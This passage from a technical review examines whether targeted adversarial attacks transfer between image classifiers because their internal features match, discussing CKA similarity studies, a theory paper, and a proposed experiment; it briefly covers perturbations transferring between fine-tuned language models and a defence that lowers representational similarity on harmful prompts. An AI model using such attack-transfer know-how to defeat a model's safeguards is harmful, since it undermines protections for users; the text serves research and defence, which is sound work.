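### Comparing features directly

Researchers can measure how similar two networks' features are without any attack, usually with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The experimenter runs the same $N$ images through both networks and collects the features of one layer from each in tables $R$ and $R'$, with one row per image and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

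$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R \rVert_F\; \lVert R'^\top R' \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if images that are close together in one network are close together in the other in the same proportions, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Rotating the features or scaling them all by the same factor does not change it.

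In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether CKA predicts transfer. They computed the CKA of every pair of 20 convolutional ImageNet networks, averaged over all pairs of layers, and ran 14 attacks, some targeted and some untargeted. The similarities were all moderate, with a mean of 0.45 and a range from 0.32 (VGG11 and DenseNet-201) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet and MNASNet, two small networks for mobile devices). They found no consistent correlation between CKA and transfer, only hints of one for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, and none for the ResNets. A second score, which counted only layers at similar depths, did not predict transfer any better.

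This was a weak test of the connection between similarity and transfer. Similarity varied little between pairs of networks, and transfer rates also varied little for most attacks, with standard deviations of 3% to 7%. Klause and Bunzel report that a decision tree predicted transfer almost without error for some attacks, but always guessing the average rate would also give a small error. For an attack whose rate has a standard deviation of 3%, the mean squared error would be 0.0009.

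The reported success rates are also strange. Projected gradient descent supposedly succeeded 75% of the time when targeted and 46% when untargeted, and the attacks that stop at the smallest possible change supposedly transferred best. The figures look more like the share of images the victim network still classified correctly. If so, the true success rates are 100% minus these figures, which reverses the sign of the correlations but doesn't change their size.

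CKA may also be the wrong measure for this question. According to *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a 2026 challenge on representational alignment, CKA over many categories mostly measures whether both networks can do the task. For example, suppose two networks each give an image two features. In both networks, the first feature is +1 for four dogs and −1 for four cars. The second is +0.3 or −0.3 and splits the dogs into pairs, but one network groups dogs 1 and 2 while the other groups dogs 1 and 3. The networks differ on the cars in the same way. CKA over all eight images is 0.99, but over the four dogs alone it is 0 because the two networks' groupings of the dogs are unrelated.

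When the entry restricted the images to dog breeds, the designs diverged. The networks with the most similar representations by CKA were those with the lowest capacity, which fits the high score of SqueezeNet and MNASNet. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) had already found that CKA was high for nearly every pair of similarly trained networks, including pairs that ignored different changes to an image.

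For attacks, behaviour on altered images matters most, and networks are less consistently alike on those images. Kapoor and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of unusual images. The early layers stayed aligned, while the deeper ones diverged in proportion to how far the images were from ordinary photographs. A photograph of a dog with an added parachute pattern is also unusual, so a similarity score from clean photographs may overstate how alike two networks' features are on attack images.

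Adversarially trained networks are the best candidates for the strong claim. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared such networks with four similarity measures. On ImageNet, the features just before the last layer grew more alike as the networks became more robust. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend. More robust networks also agreed less in their predictions on ordinary images. By the global measures, two networks' features on ImageNet were more similar for images on which their predictions disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

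Klabunde and colleagues trace the disagreement to the classification layer, and retraining it made the predictions more alike. Networks with similar features can therefore give different answers, and Gupta and colleagues' pair gives the same answers with different features, so similarity in features and agreement in answers have to be measured separately.

They also used an inversion test that comes close to a targeted attack. They changed an image of one class until its features in network A matched those of an image from another class, then ran the result through network B. For ordinary networks, the inverted images looked almost exactly like their starting images. As robustness increased, the two networks' predictions on these images agreed more, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. This fits the finding that slightly robust surrogates transfer better to distant victims, and it suggests the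 weak claim, that robust networks rely on more similar patterns.

The similarity of networks can be measured by how well attacks transfer between them. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) does this for 69 ImageNet classifiers. Each network was attacked with 50 untargeted steps at a budget of 8, and the error rates in both directions were averaged over images that both networks had classified correctly. The score is the logarithm of that average, so error rates of 40% and 20% give $\log 30 = 3.4$, and the maximum is $\log 100 = 4.6$. The basic design, such as convolutional network or transformer, influenced the score most. How the first layer divides the image mattered about as much as the choice of activation function. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was in the same cluster as the transformer Swin, and both begin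 with patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

Hwang and colleagues rightly describe their score as an approximation to the difference between two networks' decision boundaries. Decision boundaries describe which inputs get which answers, so a high score supports the weak claim, but the score does not measure the features computed between input and answer. Averaging the two directions of transfer also hides cases such as VGG19 and ResNet-50, where attacks transfer much better one way than the other.

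Language models provide the clearest case of matching features. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The versions' features had a CKA above 0.99 and an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and perturbations added to the models' internal input vectors transferred well between them. Independently developed models had cosines below 0.05, and such perturbations mostly failed to transfer. But some independent pairs also had a CKA as high as 0.99, so CKA did not separate the pairs with transfer from those without. Gupta and colleagues computed CKA from only 100 texts, and it tends to be high with so few inputs and thousands of features.

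### When agreement at the output would reach inside

The proof about identical outputs applies only when a linear layer alone follows the features, because a linear layer can undo a rotation. In a deep network, most layers feed into a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, which has a kink where a unit's value crosses zero. Rotating the features before the ReLU moves the kink, and no linear map afterwards can move it back.

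Yamins and Nayebi (2026) build on this in *Contravariance Theory*, a paper on likeness between artificial networks and brains. They call representations "weakly" alike if they match up to a linear map and "strongly" alike if their individual units match, so both terms describe internal likeness. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two neighbouring layers, the units that the task uses must also match one to one. If the task needs at least $m$ units at a layer of width $d$, at least $m/d$ of the layer's units match. For example, if the task needs at least 700 units in a layer of 1,024, at least 68% of them match.

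A second group of theorems shows that if two networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task and their last layers match up to a linear map, then so do all their earlier layers.

This theorem is the best theoretical reply to the objection that a success rate measures only the output. Under two conditions, the strong claim follows from output agreement, but the networks used in transfer experiments probably meet neither. A targeted success rate of 80% shows that the victim often gives one particular answer, not that the two outputs match linearly on every image. ImageNet classifiers also tend to have many more units than they need. *Dogs aren't Cars* found that the smallest networks align best, which fits the theorem, although the entry gives a different explanation, that small networks fall back on the signal that any competent classifier produces.

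Kapoor and colleagues' results during training cast doubt on the idea that a hard task makes networks' features similar. Nearly all the alignment between their networks appeared in the first pass over the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They conclude that shared image statistics and network design are largely responsible. If that holds generally, two networks may have similar features mostly because they process similar images in similar ways, and the similarity would be weak evidence about how they represent classes.

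### An experiment that would separate the claims

Neither transfer rates nor similarity scores alone can decide between the claims. An experiment could do so by comparing perturbations that look equally like the target and succeed equally well on the surrogate, and then examining the victim's internal features. For example, the surrogate could be ResNet-50 and the victim DenseNet-121.

1. On ordinary photographs, fit a linear map $M$ from the surrogate's features at one layer to the victim's features at a layer of similar depth, and check on new photographs that it works.
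2. For each test photograph and target class, make one perturbation with a feature attack such as FDA at that layer and another with a long logit attack on the output.
3. Match each pair. Both perturbations should change the pixels by the same typical amount and give the target the same lead over other classes on the surrogate. People who see only the stretched perturbations should also name the target equally often.
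4. Compare the two success rates on the victim.
5. Compute how far each perturbation moves the features of the surrogate, $\Delta_s = f_s(x+\delta) - f_s(x)$, and of the victim, $\Delta_v = f_v(x+\delta) - f_v(x)$. Then measure $\cos(M\Delta_s, \Delta_v)$, the agreement between the change that the map predicts and the change that occurs.

For comparison, the experimenter should compute the same cosine with $\Delta_v$ from the same photograph perturbed toward a different target. The experimenter should also check whether real parachutes are among the nearest neighbours of the victim's features for the perturbed photograph, which an auxiliary classifier's score cannot show.

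If only the weak claim is true, the two kinds of perturbation should do about equally well on the victim once they look equally like a parachute. The cosine should be little higher than in the comparison, even for images that the victim assigns to the target. If the strong claim is true, the map fitted on ordinary photographs should also predict what the attack does inside the victim. Feature attacks should keep an advantage even when both kinds of perturbation look equally like a parachute, because they change more of what the two networks share. If the map worked on clean photographs but failed on perturbed ones, that would mean that the networks represent ordinary parachutes alike and that the attack succeeds in some other way.

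The matching in the third step is likely to be the hard part. FDA and the logit attack may produce patterns so different in clarity that few pairs match, and those that do may come from unusual photographs.

A complementary experiment would change how alike the networks' representations are and measure the effect on transfer. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence for language models based on this principle. It trains a small add-on that lowers the CKA between the defended model and a fixed "anchor" model on harmful prompts, on the hypothesis that shared geometry lets attacks transfer. For image classifiers, one could train two victims to reproduce the surrogate's outputs equally closely on clean photographs, but lower the CKA with the surrogate in only one. If targeted attacks transferred equally well to both, similar internal representations would not be necessary for transfer. If they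 transferred less to the altered victim, the experimenter would still have to check that the training had not also changed which pixel patterns that victim responds to.
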